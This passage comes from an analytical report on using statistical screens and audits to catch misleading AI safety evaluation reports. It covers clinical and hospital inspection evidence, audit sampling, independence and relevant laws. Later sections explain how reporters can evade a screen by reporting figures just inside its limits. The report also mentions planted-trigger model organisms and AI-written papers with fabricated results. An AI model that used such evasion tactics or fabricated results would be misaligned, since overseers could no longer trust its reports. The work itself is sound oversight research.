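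The secondary result is fairly credible because the researchers planned the analysis in advance, but it shows how much the answer depends on what counts as a problem. If nearly every site has a problem, no screen can separate good sites from bad. Auditors of AI safety reports could face the same difficulty. Developers' records in the Every Eval Ever database contained none of the basic settings that researchers looked for, so an auditor who treated every missing setting as a failure would fail almost every report, whether or not the screen had flagged it.

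Critical findings, the most serious grade, were about twice as common at flagged sites (36% compared with 19%), although chance could explain this difference too. Only three triggers were even modestly associated with problems: slow answers to data questions, departures from the protocol and general concern. Late forms, a common reason for visits, did not clearly predict problems.

Stenning and colleagues concluded that triggered monitoring has promise but did not distinguish well enough between sites in these trials. The monitors knew which sites were flagged and checked more consent forms there, which could have exaggerated the difference between flagged and unflagged sites. However, the difference was larger when consent findings were excluded, so the extra forms are unlikely to explain it.

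Cragg and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 52% from the main result, but this figure depends on the study's equal numbers of flagged and unflagged sites. In a trial with 20 flagged sites and 80 unflagged ones, the same rates of problems would give a sensitivity of 21%, because most of the sites with problems would be unflagged.

*Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) is a later study, larger but less direct. It examined 1,111 sites in 159 trials. Statistical software from CluePoints, the company behind the study, had flagged all these sites, and the trial teams had investigated them. By the time the teams closed their investigations, the anomaly score had improved at 83% of the sites. In two older trials without such monitoring, it improved at 56% of the sites that the software would have flagged.

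Some improvement is likely even if nobody acts, because a site that crosses a threshold partly by bad luck will tend to look more ordinary later. The older trials allow for this, but they supplied only 43 sites, and the researchers measured those sites at the end of the trial instead of when a team decided a problem was solved. A better score shows only that the site's data had become more typical. The study doesn't report how many flags were right and has no information about problems at unflagged sites.

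The systematic review *Monitoring strategies for clinical intervention studies* (Klatte, Pauli-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) found that the evidence on monitoring methods in general was limited in quantity and quality.

### Hospital inspections

England's hospital regulators have used statistics for longer to choose which hospitals to inspect, and their first system closely resembles screening developers' safety reports. From 2005–06, the board of every NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) had to declare publicly whether it met a set of core standards. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, the regulator then compared these declarations with other data, which by 2007–08 included more than 1,700 items from 35 organisations. It inspected the 10% of trusts with the most suspicious declarations, along with a random sample of the rest.

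In 2006, inspectors overturned 26% of the declarations they checked at the high-risk trusts and 13% at the randomly chosen ones. This difference was statistically significant, so targeted inspections did find more false or mistaken claims than random ones. But only 10% of trusts were in the high-risk group. At these rates, if trusts made similar numbers of declarations, that group would account for only about 18% of all the wrong declarations, and the rest would be at trusts that had not been flagged.

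The Care Quality Commission, which took over as regulator in 2009, later introduced a simpler tool called Intelligent Monitoring. It combined about 150 equally weighted indicators, such as death rates, waiting times and staff surveys, into one risk score for each trust. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with the results of 103 later inspections. Inspectors gave one of the two lowest ratings to 39 of the 50 trusts in the high-risk group (78%) and 43 of the 53 in the low-risk group (81%), so the tool did not help find poor performance as the regulator defined it.

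The tool did somewhat better at finding the worst trusts. Of the 27 inspections of trusts in the highest risk band, 6 led to a rating of "Inadequate", compared with 7 of the other 76. Still, it missed more than half of the inadequate trusts, and the researchers reported this division of the risk bands as the most significant of several they had tried.

Griffiths and colleagues could not tell why the tool failed. Its indicators may have been poor, trust-wide data may have hidden a bad department, or the inspectors' ratings may have been unreliable. They suggested that the regulator might do better to inspect every trust in turn or choose trusts at random, because poor ratings were so common.

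Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, tested whether a better combination of the same indicators would predict the ratings. They had complete data on 57 indicators for 120 trusts. A statistical model fitted to the first half of the trusts reproduced all of that half's ratings, but it predicted only 24% of the other half's ratings correctly, about as often as chance.

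The model had almost as many indicators as trusts, so it could fit the first half perfectly without learning anything general. A team that tuned an AI safety screen on a few dozen audited reports could make the same mistake, so it would need to test the screen on other reports. Allen and colleagues also criticised reducing each indicator to three levels of risk. The safety indicators had 94% of their values in the lowest level, although inspectors found much more variation in safety.

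Online feedback worked better. *Wisdom of patients* (Griffiths and Leaver, 2017) averaged one-to-five-star ratings of hospitals from the 90 days before an inspection. Patients left some of these ratings on an NHS website and Facebook, and a computer model produced the rest by scoring how positive tweets about the quality of care were. Of the 80 hospitals with the lowest averages, 70 received one of the two lowest inspection ratings. Choosing 80 of the 262 hospitals at random would have found about 58 such hospitals. The study was retrospective, so the regulator had not chosen its inspections this way.

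The research organisation Picker found that models based on patient surveys predicted the ratings of general practitioners' surgeries no better than assuming that every practice was rated good, as 72% were. It also found survey questions that could identify practices with a higher risk of a poor rating. Both can be true because a screen can help inspectors choose which practices to visit even if it is no more accurate overall than a rule that flags nothing.

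### How much targeting adds

The table compares how often inspectors found problems in the flagged and unflagged groups.

| Study | What counted as a problem | Flagged | Unflagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stenning and colleagues | Any new serious finding | 88% | 81% | 1.1 |
| Stenning and colleagues | The same, without re-consent | 86% | 60% | 1.4 |
| Spiegelhalter and colleagues | Declaration overturned | 26% | 13% | 2.0 |
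| Griffiths and colleagues | Either of the two lowest ratings | 78% | 81% | 1.0 |
| Griffiths and colleagues | Lowest rating | 22% | 9% | 2.4 |
| Griffiths and Leaver | Either of the two lowest ratings | 88% | 65% | 1.3 |
| Griffiths and Leaver | Lowest rating | 18% | 9% | 2.0 |

At best, targeted audits found problems at roughly twice the rate of untargeted ones. The improvement was smallest where problems were most common, partly because targeting can't raise the rate much when inspectors already find something at most of the places they visit. Misleading safety reports might be rarer, in which case targeting could raise the rate by more.

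Even so, these results make the screens in the 200-report example look optimistic. With the looser screen, 39% of flagged reports and about 2% of unflagged ones would have problems, a ratio of 18. A screen as accurate as Intelligent Monitoring was at finding inadequate trusts would have a sensitivity of 46% and a false positive rate of 23%. Applied to the 200 reports, it would flag about 49, of which fewer than 5 would have problems. Auditing 49 reports at random would find between 2 and 3 with problems.

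Safety reports may be easier to screen than hospitals in one respect, because a reviewer with a matched pair compares two measurements of the same thing, while the hospital tools relied on indirect signs of the quality of care. When a developer reports results from a private test that nobody else has run, the reviewer also has only indirect evidence, and the hospital results are probably a better guide.

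### Why some audits must be random

Suppose a screen flags 16 of 200 reports, and auditors find that 6 of the 16 are misleading. Then 38% of the flags were right, but the audits don't show how many misleading reports the screen missed. The screen's sensitivity would be 60% if the 184 unflagged reports included 4 misleading ones, but only 13% if they included 40.

One method that Cragg and colleagues reviewed flagged five of the six clinical trial sites where regulators found serious problems, a sensitivity of 83%. But regulators had inspected only 21 of 413 sites, so nobody knows how many problems the method missed at the other 392.

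Auditing a random sample of the unflagged reports fills the gap. If there are *U* unflagged reports and auditors find *x* misleading ones in a random sample of *m*, the estimates are:

misleading reports missed = *U* × *x*/*m*

sensitivity = *t* / (*t* + *U* × *x*/*m*)

Here *t* is the number of misleading reports that auditors found among the flagged ones. With *t* = 6, if they audit 46 of the 184 unflagged reports and find one misleading report, they would estimate that the screen missed 4 and that its sensitivity is 6/10, or 60%. The same sample also provides the missing figure for how common misleading reports are, an estimated 10 out of 200.

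Judged on its own, a random audit would not pass the threshold rule, because an unflagged report in the example has only about a 2% chance of being misleading, far below even the 10% threshold. Random audits are useful mainly because they improve later decisions, although the possibility of one may also deter misreporting. When the hospital regulator's random inspections exposed a problem that the screen had missed, staff used that case to choose better data for the next round.

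### How many random audits are enough

A sample of 46 is too small to reliably estimate how many misleading reports the screen missed. If the 184 unflagged reports include 4 misleading ones, auditors would have a 31% chance of finding none and concluding that the screen had missed nothing. They would have a 21% chance of finding two, which would lower the estimated sensitivity to 43%.

A useful estimate of sensitivity requires results from many batches. Suppose reviewers screen ten batches of 200 reports and audit every flagged report, plus 27 random unflagged ones per batch. They would find about 60 misleading reports through flags and about 6 through the 270 random audits. The estimated sensitivity would be 59%, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 80%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many random audits. Each batch would already include more random audits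 (27) than targeted ones (15 or 16).

Showing that flags are better than chance is much easier, provided the screen is good. If auditors examined 16 flagged reports and 16 random unflagged ones, and found 6 misleading reports among the flagged and none among the unflagged, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But with a screen as weak as Intelligent Monitoring, they would need about 280 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A small pilot could therefore identify an excellent screen but could not distinguish a mediocre one from a useless one.

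Auditors can use a limited budget better by sampling more heavily where they expect to find problems. They might audit half of the reports that were almost flagged and one in fourteen of the other unflagged reports. To keep the estimate of missed reports unbiased, they would count each misleading report from the first group as two and each from the second as fourteen. Every unflagged report must have some chance of selection, or the estimate will omit any misleading reports among those excluded. The drawback is that finding just one misleading report in the second group would add 14 to the estimate.

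The audits also have to be equally thorough for flagged and unflagged reports. If auditors miss the same share of misleading reports in both groups, they will underestimate how common such reports are, but their estimate of the screen's sensitivity will still be right on average. If they look harder at flagged reports, they will overestimate its sensitivity. For example, if they recognise 90% of the misleading reports among the flagged ones but only 60% among the others, they would estimate the looser screen's sensitivity at 69% instead of 60%. Mixing flagged and randomly chosen reports, without telling the auditors which are which, would largely prevent this.

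## What must an audit of a flagged report check, and who can carry it out?

A flag shows that a result is unusual, and an audit has to find out why. In the earlier example, a developer reported an attack success rate of 1.0% when seven outside evaluators averaged 6.6% for the same model. The easiest steps in auditing that result are questions the developer could answer in an afternoon, and the steps that take the most work involve repeating the test or searching the company's records. An auditor who starts with the easiest steps may be able to stop early after finding an explanation that accounts for the size of the gap and checking that it is true.

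### Settings, version and safeguards

The auditor should first ask for the settings, which developers rarely publish: the list of requests, the number of attempts at each, the grader and its instructions, the scoring rule, and the treatment of errors and blank answers. A difference in any of these could explain the whole gap. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, a developer that made one attempt per request would report about 1%, while outsiders who made seven independent attempts and counted any success would report about 6.8%.

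The auditor should also ask whether the model had any standing instructions during the test, such as the undisclosed order described earlier to be cautious. A denial proves little by itself, but a written denial is useful because later steps may show it to be false.

The auditor next confirms which version of the model the developer tested and which safeguards were on. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that even small changes to filters, instructions or tools can alter a model's behaviour. If the developer left its filters on and the outsiders switched them off, both figures could be right. The auditor can test this explanation by running the same requests with the filters on and with them off.

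This step can also expose a developer that tested a more cautious model than the one it released. The auditor would send the same prompts to both models and compare the patterns in their answers, a method that *Frontier AI Auditing* includes in its more thorough audits. The comparison only works if the developer kept a copy of the model it tested.

### Recomputing the figure from the logs

With the item-by-item log, the auditor can count the successful attacks and check that every request has an answer and a mark. This would reveal an arithmetic error, or show that the developer had dropped inconvenient requests before calculating the rate. The auditor may also find results for requests that nobody ran.

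Software can do some of this work. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, automated a similar check for research papers written by AI systems. Their method gives a paper and its code to a coding agent, an AI model that can read files and run programs. The agent works in four stages:

1. It lists every number in the tables and results sections, along with the figure labels, as a separate claim.
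2. It reads the code and any saved results, looking for contradictions.
3. It runs the code for claims that it still cannot settle.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts: verified, data fabrication, experiment fabrication, result fabrication, no code files, or insufficient evidence.

The researchers applied this to 144 papers containing 6,978 claims. The agent verified half of the claims, could not check 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabrications. They use "fabrication" for any mismatch between a paper and its code or results, including programming mistakes, so the 21.2% doesn't measure deliberate invention.

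Human experts reviewed the fabrications that the method had flagged in 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of 144 (98.6%) when the agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, and 270 of 337 (80.1%) when it was OpenAI's Codex. The experts did not search for fabrications that the agents had missed, so the study does not measure sensitivity. But both agents examined the same papers. If they divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code caught at most 53% of the fabrications (142 of at least 270).

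Its precision might also be lower on safety reports, where wrong figures may be rarer. The 30 papers probably contained about 1,450 claims, so Claude Code's two false alarms imply a false positive rate of around 0.2%, and Codex's 67 a rate of nearly 6%. If only 1% of the figures in safety reports were wrong and Claude Code caught half of them, roughly three-quarters of the figures it flagged would actually be wrong. For Codex, the share would be only about one in seven, even if it caught every wrong figure.

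In 85.9% of the study's 206 claims with a result that did not match, the published number contradicted saved logs or files, so the agent could find the problem without running anything. AI reviewers that relied mainly on the text of the papers missed more than 85% of the fabrications that the method detected in a set of conference submissions. Automation therefore looks promising for recomputing figures, but only if the developer hands over its files, and a person should check each detection before anyone accuses the developer. Chen and colleagues studied papers by AI systems that had often taken shortcuts openly, whereas a developer that wanted to deceive an auditor could make its logs match its report.

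### Regrading a sample of answers

A correct total may come from a lenient grader, so the auditor should regrade a random sample of the answers. If the developer's true attack success rate is 6%, 30 of its 500 requests succeeded. The developer counted only 5, so its grader must have missed 25 successes among the other 495 answers. A random sample of 50 of those answers would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of the missed successes.

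One overlooked success doesn't explain the gap, so the auditor needs a larger sample to estimate the true rate. Suppose the auditor regrades 200 of the 495 answers and finds 10 successful attacks. The estimated number of successes is then 5 + 495 × 10/200, or about 30, which is a rate of 6.0% with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 8%. In that case, a lenient grader would explain nearly all of the gap.

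The auditor has to choose the sample of answers, because a developer could pick ones it knew were harmless. At least two people should grade each answer without seeing the original mark, using the same definition of success as the outside evaluators. If they agree with the developer's marks, the auditor can rule out the original grader as the main cause of the anomaly, although regrading doesn't show whether the answers are real.

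### How large a rerun has to be

Rerunning the test avoids that problem, because the auditor collects new answers directly from the model. The first rerun should copy the developer's method exactly. If it gives about 1%, the developer's figure is reproducible, and the auditor can switch to the outsiders' grader, software and number of attempts one at a time to see which change raises the rate. If it gives 6%, the developer's figure or its description of the test is wrong. The cause could be a forged log, an undisclosed instruction or an honest mistake in the records.

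The rerun can be small when the rates are far apart. To tell a true rate of 1% from one of 6%, the auditor needs 110 different requests and should reject the 1% figure if four or more attacks succeed. This test has a false positive rate of about 2.5% if the true rate is 1%, and 90% power if it is 6%. Running 11 requests ten times each would not be equivalent, because repeated attempts at one request tend to have similar outcomes.

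This calculation treats the developer's 1% as exact, although it came from a sample. When the auditor measures both rates, for example with the safeguards on and then off, each test needs about this many requests:

*n* = [1.645 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 1.282 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.645 sets a one-sided 5% significance level, and 1.282 sets 90% power.

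| Rates to tell apart | Requests needed in each test |
|---|---|
| 1% and 6% | 230 |
| 1% and 3% | 840 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,530 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,900 |

A two-sided test of 1% against 6% would need 282 requests instead of 230. Halving the gap between the rates takes about four times as many requests, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. For the same one-point gap, telling 5% from 6% takes more requests than telling 1% from 2%, because chance variation is larger at higher rates.

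Rerunning a few hundred short requests costs little, so it may be cheaper than paying people to regrade the answers. In tests of agents, each task may take hours of computing, so the auditor might rerun only a small sample of tasks and rely more on the logs.

### Fresh requests and the full list of tests

If the developer trained the model on the test requests, the score may be too good, and a rerun with the same requests won't reveal this. To check for it, the auditor can write new requests of the same kind. If the model answers 1% of the old requests and 6% of the new ones, the published figure was accurate but understates how often the model answers harmful requests in general.

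The new requests might be harder, so the auditor should also try both sets on several other models. If only the flagged developer's model does worse on the new set, difficulty is an unlikely explanation. Even then, the original requests may have leaked into the training data accidentally. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's questions, since otherwise the fresh test could be used only once. In the example, the outsiders gave the same requests to the same model, so a leak would have lowered their rates too and can't explain why the developer's was lower.

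The final step is to ask the developer for a list of every test it ran, including abandoned ones. This is the only step that directly addresses selective reporting. The list would reveal the three successful jailbreaks that a developer discussed earlier left out, or the nine worse runs behind a published best of ten. It would also clear a developer of selective reporting if it had run the test once and been lucky.

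Asking the developer for a list of its tests takes little effort, but verifying that the list is complete may take more work than all the other steps together. An auditor could compare the list with records of computing use, inspect logs at random and interview staff in confidence. But a small test uses so little computing that it might not stand out in the records. The auditor can therefore prove that the developer left a test off the list, but can't prove that the list is complete.

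### Access to the developer's records

An auditor can do the early steps with little more than answers to questions and ordinary access to the model, but the company holds the logs and the list of tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, which depend largely on how much the auditor can see.

| Level | Typical access | Misreporting it could detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
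| 1 | The model, with safeguards on and off, and limited documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Samples of test logs, internal documents, staff interviews | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | About $1 million or more |
| 3 | All models, systems and decisions, over several years | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, tamper-evident monitoring | Deliberate deception, including small hidden projects | Several million dollars a year |

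The paper regards the two highest levels as not yet feasible. Audits at the first two levels are unlikely to detect fraud, because the auditor still relies on the company to some extent. This limit matters less when checking a single flagged number, because an auditor who reruns the test can discover that the number is wrong even if every document is forged, provided the developer supplies the right model. Finding out who forged the documents would require much deeper access.

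These very rough cost estimates are for auditing a whole AI system or company, so checking one number should cost less. But if it cost $300,000, auditing a report with a 10% chance of being misleading would be worthwhile only if catching a misleading report avoided more than $3 million of harm. That is 15 times the threshold in the earlier example, which assumed a $20,000 audit.

Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, under confidentiality agreements, to keep dangerous material from leaking. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly propose private review for research papers when publishing the evidence would be dangerous. Under their proposal, a claim whose evidence can't be reviewed even privately can remain in the paper as background, but it can't support a conclusion that a model is safe enough to release.

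*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors may. The same rule would suit audits of flagged reports. The company should also be able to correct factual errors in the draft findings and have its objections recorded.

Auditors need enough time as well. Huo reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five working days before its release and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An audit of a published report could avoid this problem because it would not have to meet a release date.

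### Independence from the developer

Auditors often become dependent on the company that grants them access. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company and that auditing firms not get much of their income from one client. Payment must not depend on the findings. The paper considers these safeguards insufficient if the company chooses its auditor, because an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. For a flagged report, the body that runs the screen could choose the auditor and pay them from a common fund.

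Current arrangements fall short of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, takes no payment from AI companies but has acknowledged that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Huo also reports that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, puts the computing credits for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack at about $400,000. OpenAI provided the credits free. For the investigation, METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

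In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises them access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to watch models during training and speak to staff. This access would make it much easier to inspect logs and look for unreported tests.

But Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic thinks pooled or government money should eventually replace this arrangement. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators independent. One condition was that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with AI companies. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic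 to promote its AI tools to other firms, so it appears to fail that condition.

Complete separation between auditors and companies may be impractical. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a consultancy that assesses the safety of systems, told Huo that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A screen's operator could reduce the risk from such ties by assigning the rerun and the inspection of the company's records to different auditors, and by publishing each auditor's ties.

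### Who can require an audit

As of late 2026, none of the main laws and pledges on AI audits provides for an audit when a statistical screen flags a report. Illinois comes closest to imposing a general duty to audit. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's SB 315 as the first American state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require them.

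From 2028, SB 315 will require a developer to hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

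The audit is annual and checks whether the developer has complied with the law, so an unusual score would not trigger one. However, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) puts the audit duty in the same section as a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore reasonably investigate a flagged result on biological weapons during the audit, but probably not one on rude language. The ban excludes reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect many developers with inflated figures. The Illinois Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which would make screening easier.

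California's governor signed two bills on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither appears to require developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which the state will certify organisations to assess AI models, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors and, according to CalMatters' summary, includes rules against conflicts of interest and a power to remove auditors who break them. In its analysis of a 2025 version, the state Senate Judiciary Committee said the register would help identify reliable auditors if a future law required audits.

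The European Commission can act on its own initiative. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can request information from developers of general-purpose models. If the information is insufficient to judge whether a developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate systemic risks, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse access. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation for systemic risks by formally alerting the Commission to a suspected risk. A statistical flag could be part of the evidence for an alert, but the Commission would still decide whether to act.

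The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. It includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on safety practices, Huo reports, but it gives outsiders no power to demand an audit. The pledges on embedded evaluators are also voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said his company would offer access similar to Anthropic's. Evaluators already inside a company could investigate a flagged report without a new law if their contracts let them choose what to examine and publish what they find. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

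## What does the screen miss when all reports share a bias or reporters know the rule?

An audit begins only after the screen flags a report. The screen flags only reports that differ from the others, so it misses any error that all the evaluators make. Evaluators who know the rule can also avoid a flag by keeping their figures close to everyone else's.

### When every figure is wrong by the same amount

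Suppose that a model really answers 12% of harmful requests, but every evaluator uses a grader that makes the rate look 5 points lower. Evaluators who should have reported 10%, 12% and 14% report 5%, 7% and 9%. The average also falls by 5 points, so each report's distance from it stays the same:

(rate − 5) − (average − 5) = rate − average

When all reports share a bias, medians and robust estimates shift with it. Separating model effects from evaluator effects doesn't help either, because it only compares evaluators with each other.

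If one of eight evaluators used an accurate grader, it would report about 12% while the other seven averaged 7%. With a standard deviation of 2 points between evaluators, its z-score would be about +2.3, so the only accurate report would look anomalous.

A shared AI grader could easily cause an error this large. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automated graders with human reviewers on the same 596 answers. The published error rates imply that the humans judged about 45% of the answers harmful, while a classifier built for the task flagged 53% and three small general-purpose models flagged 36%, 8% and 3%. If every evaluator chose the model that flagged 3% to save money, they would all agree on a rate about 15 times too low.

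The error can also go the other way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked AI judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they substantially overstated the success of attacks. It corrects a reported rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of "successful" attacks that really succeeded. That removes false successes but not missed ones. A fuller correction also divides by recall, the share of real successes that the judge catches:

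true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

For the model that would have reported 36%, precision was 0.81 and recall was 0.648. Multiplying 36% by precision alone gives 29%, while also dividing by recall gives the human figure of 45%.

Using a variety of graders should help if they make different mistakes. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), eight graders marked 1,040 responses, of which humans considered 48 successful attacks. One grader missed only three of the 48, so all eight missed at most three in common. But OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 and wrongly marked 45 other responses as successes. Its total of 58 is close to the human count, but humans agreed with only 13 of the 58.

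Other evidence is less encouraging. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Neither result comes from grading jailbreaks, but both suggest that counting judges overstates the evidence. If *R* judges have equally variable errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

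effective number = *R* / (1 + (*R* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, eight judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges could be worth more than two.

Shared test software or test conditions can have the same effect. The software might, for example, stop every evaluator's runs too early. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that a model's output depends on how people access it and whether it can search the web. If every evaluator tests through the programming interface with search turned off, they may all miss the same failures in the public product. Standard methods therefore make reports easier to compare but shared errors more likely.

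Public test items that have leaked into a model's training data are another common cause, because they flatter every evaluator's score.

### A model with a known failure rate

Laboratories have the same problem, which they handle by testing a sample whose contents the organiser knows. In the earlier water-testing example, the sample contained 4.0 micrograms per litre, but the laboratories' average was 3.2. Comparing the laboratories only with each other would have hidden this shared error of 20%. ISO therefore treats reference materials and the participants' consensus as separate sources for the assigned value, and includes a procedure for comparing the assigned value with an independent reference.

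For AI, an organiser could choose a model, establish its attack success rate separately, and give evaluators access without naming the model. An evaluator who knew which model it was could look up the rate or test it more carefully than usual.

Suppose that the organiser has people grade the model's answers to about 4,200 requests and finds a rate of 12%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. Eight evaluators then report an average of 7%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average has a standard error of 2/√8, or 0.71, so the difference is:

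(7 − 12) / √(0.5² + 0.71²) ≈ −5.8 standard errors

The common bias is now obvious, although no single evaluator looks unusual beside the others.

The organiser could also build a fault into the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a problem, such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger. It says that outsiders could use them to audit a company's safety methods. If an evaluator missed the planted fault, the organiser would know that the evaluator had a weakness, but would still not know how often the model fails in other ways.

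Evaluators need to test a grader on sound samples as well as faulty ones, since a grader that rejects everything will catch every planted fault. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) tried this on an AI system checking organic chemistry. The system missed two planted errors at first and found them when asked to check again, but it also raised speculative concerns about the correct sample. The demonstration used single runs, so it shows how such a test could work rather than how often AI graders fail it.

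A reference value is much harder to establish for safety than for a water sample. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that thermometers have physical reference points, such as the freezing point of water, while safety benchmarks usually treat the verdicts of an automated labeller or AI judge as correct. A reference rate from an AI judge could contain the bias it is supposed to expose. Human graders avoid this circularity but may disagree about what counts as harm. The rate also depends on which requests are used and how many attempts are allowed, so the organiser can establish it only for one specified test.

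The model must also stay the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that a company can change a hosted model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), filters or servers without changing its name. An organiser could avoid this by running its own fixed copy of an open-weight model, but evaluators might recognise the model from its style.

A grader that scores the reference model accurately may still misjudge other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same family, because the judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It recommends checking each pair of judge and model against known answers. Testing the judge on one reference model wouldn't cover the other pairs, and no reference model would reveal that another model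 had trained on the test items.

### The inspection game

A shared bias can be innocent, but evaluators may also adjust their reports because they know how the screen works. Game theorists study this kind of problem as an inspection game. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines it as a contest between an inspector and a party that is supposed to follow rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them quickly and with high probability. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field grew out of arms control in the 1960s and now covers auditing and environmental surveillance.

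Suppose that a developer gains *g* from a misleading report if nobody detects it and loses *F* if an auditor does. If the chance of an audit is *a* and an audit detects the problem with probability *d*, the developer's expected gain is:

(1 − *ad*)*g* − *adF* = *g* − *ad*(*g* + *F*)

Misreporting stops paying when:

*a* ≥ *g* / (*d*(*g* + *F*))

With *g* = 1, *F* = 4 and *d* = 0.8, the chance of an audit has to be at least 25%. If auditors detect only 20% of misleading reports, they have to audit every report.

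Sometimes even auditing every report would not deter a developer from submitting a misleading one. If a misleading report brought in $10 million and the only cost of getting caught were Illinois's $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation, the formula would give a required audit rate of 114% for auditors who detect 80% of misleading reports. The total cost of getting caught, including lost customers, would have to reach $2.5 million for universal audits to deter the developer.

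Reviewers have incentives too. In the earlier example, an audit cost $20,000 and avoided $200,000 of harm if the report was misleading. Leaving aside the harm of false suspicion, reviewers who audit only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost would stop once fewer than 10% of reports were misleading, and reporters would then gain from misreporting again. In the simplest version of the game, misreporting therefore settles at 10%, and a larger penalty reduces the number of audits but not the number of misleading reports. Reviewers can do better by publicly committing to an audit rate and paying for the audits in advance, so that they keep auditing even when nearly everyone is honest.

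### Reporting just inside the limits

A screen makes the chance of an audit depend on the reported figure. In the example of eight evaluators, the seven outsiders averaged 6.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.29 points after allowing for differences between evaluators. A one-sided 5% rule flags any figure below about 2.9%. A developer that had measured 6.6% could report 3% and avoid a flag.

Suppose reviewers audit every flagged report and 5% of the others. With the same *g*, *F* and *d* as before, a misleading report has an expected gain of −3 if it is flagged and +0.8 if it falls just inside the limit, so the rule deters extreme claims but makes moderate exaggeration attractive.

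Smaller exaggerations probably bring smaller gains and so may need fewer audits. An audit rate of 6% is enough if *g* is 0.2, while 42% is needed if *g* is 2. Reviewers could therefore raise the chance of an audit gradually as reports become more flattering, instead of jumping from 5% to 100% at a cut-off. But small exaggerations are also harder to detect. If auditors catch only 20% of those worth 0.2, the required rate rises to 24%, almost the same as when *g* is 1.

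Honest evaluators may also shift their reported results towards the middle to avoid an audit, which narrows the spread. If reviewers then recalculate their limits from the new reports, the limits tighten and evaluators with unusual but honest results face more pressure.

### How banks reported LIBOR

LIBOR, an interest rate calculated from banks' own reports, had a similar problem. Each working day, about 16 large banks reported what it would cost them to borrow dollars from other banks. The organisers dropped the four highest and four lowest quotes, averaged the rest, and published every bank's quote. Dropping the highest and lowest quotes protected LIBOR from a few extreme reports but not from a bias that most banks shared. A high quote suggested that other banks considered the borrower risky, so during the financial crisis banks could look safer by quoting low rates.

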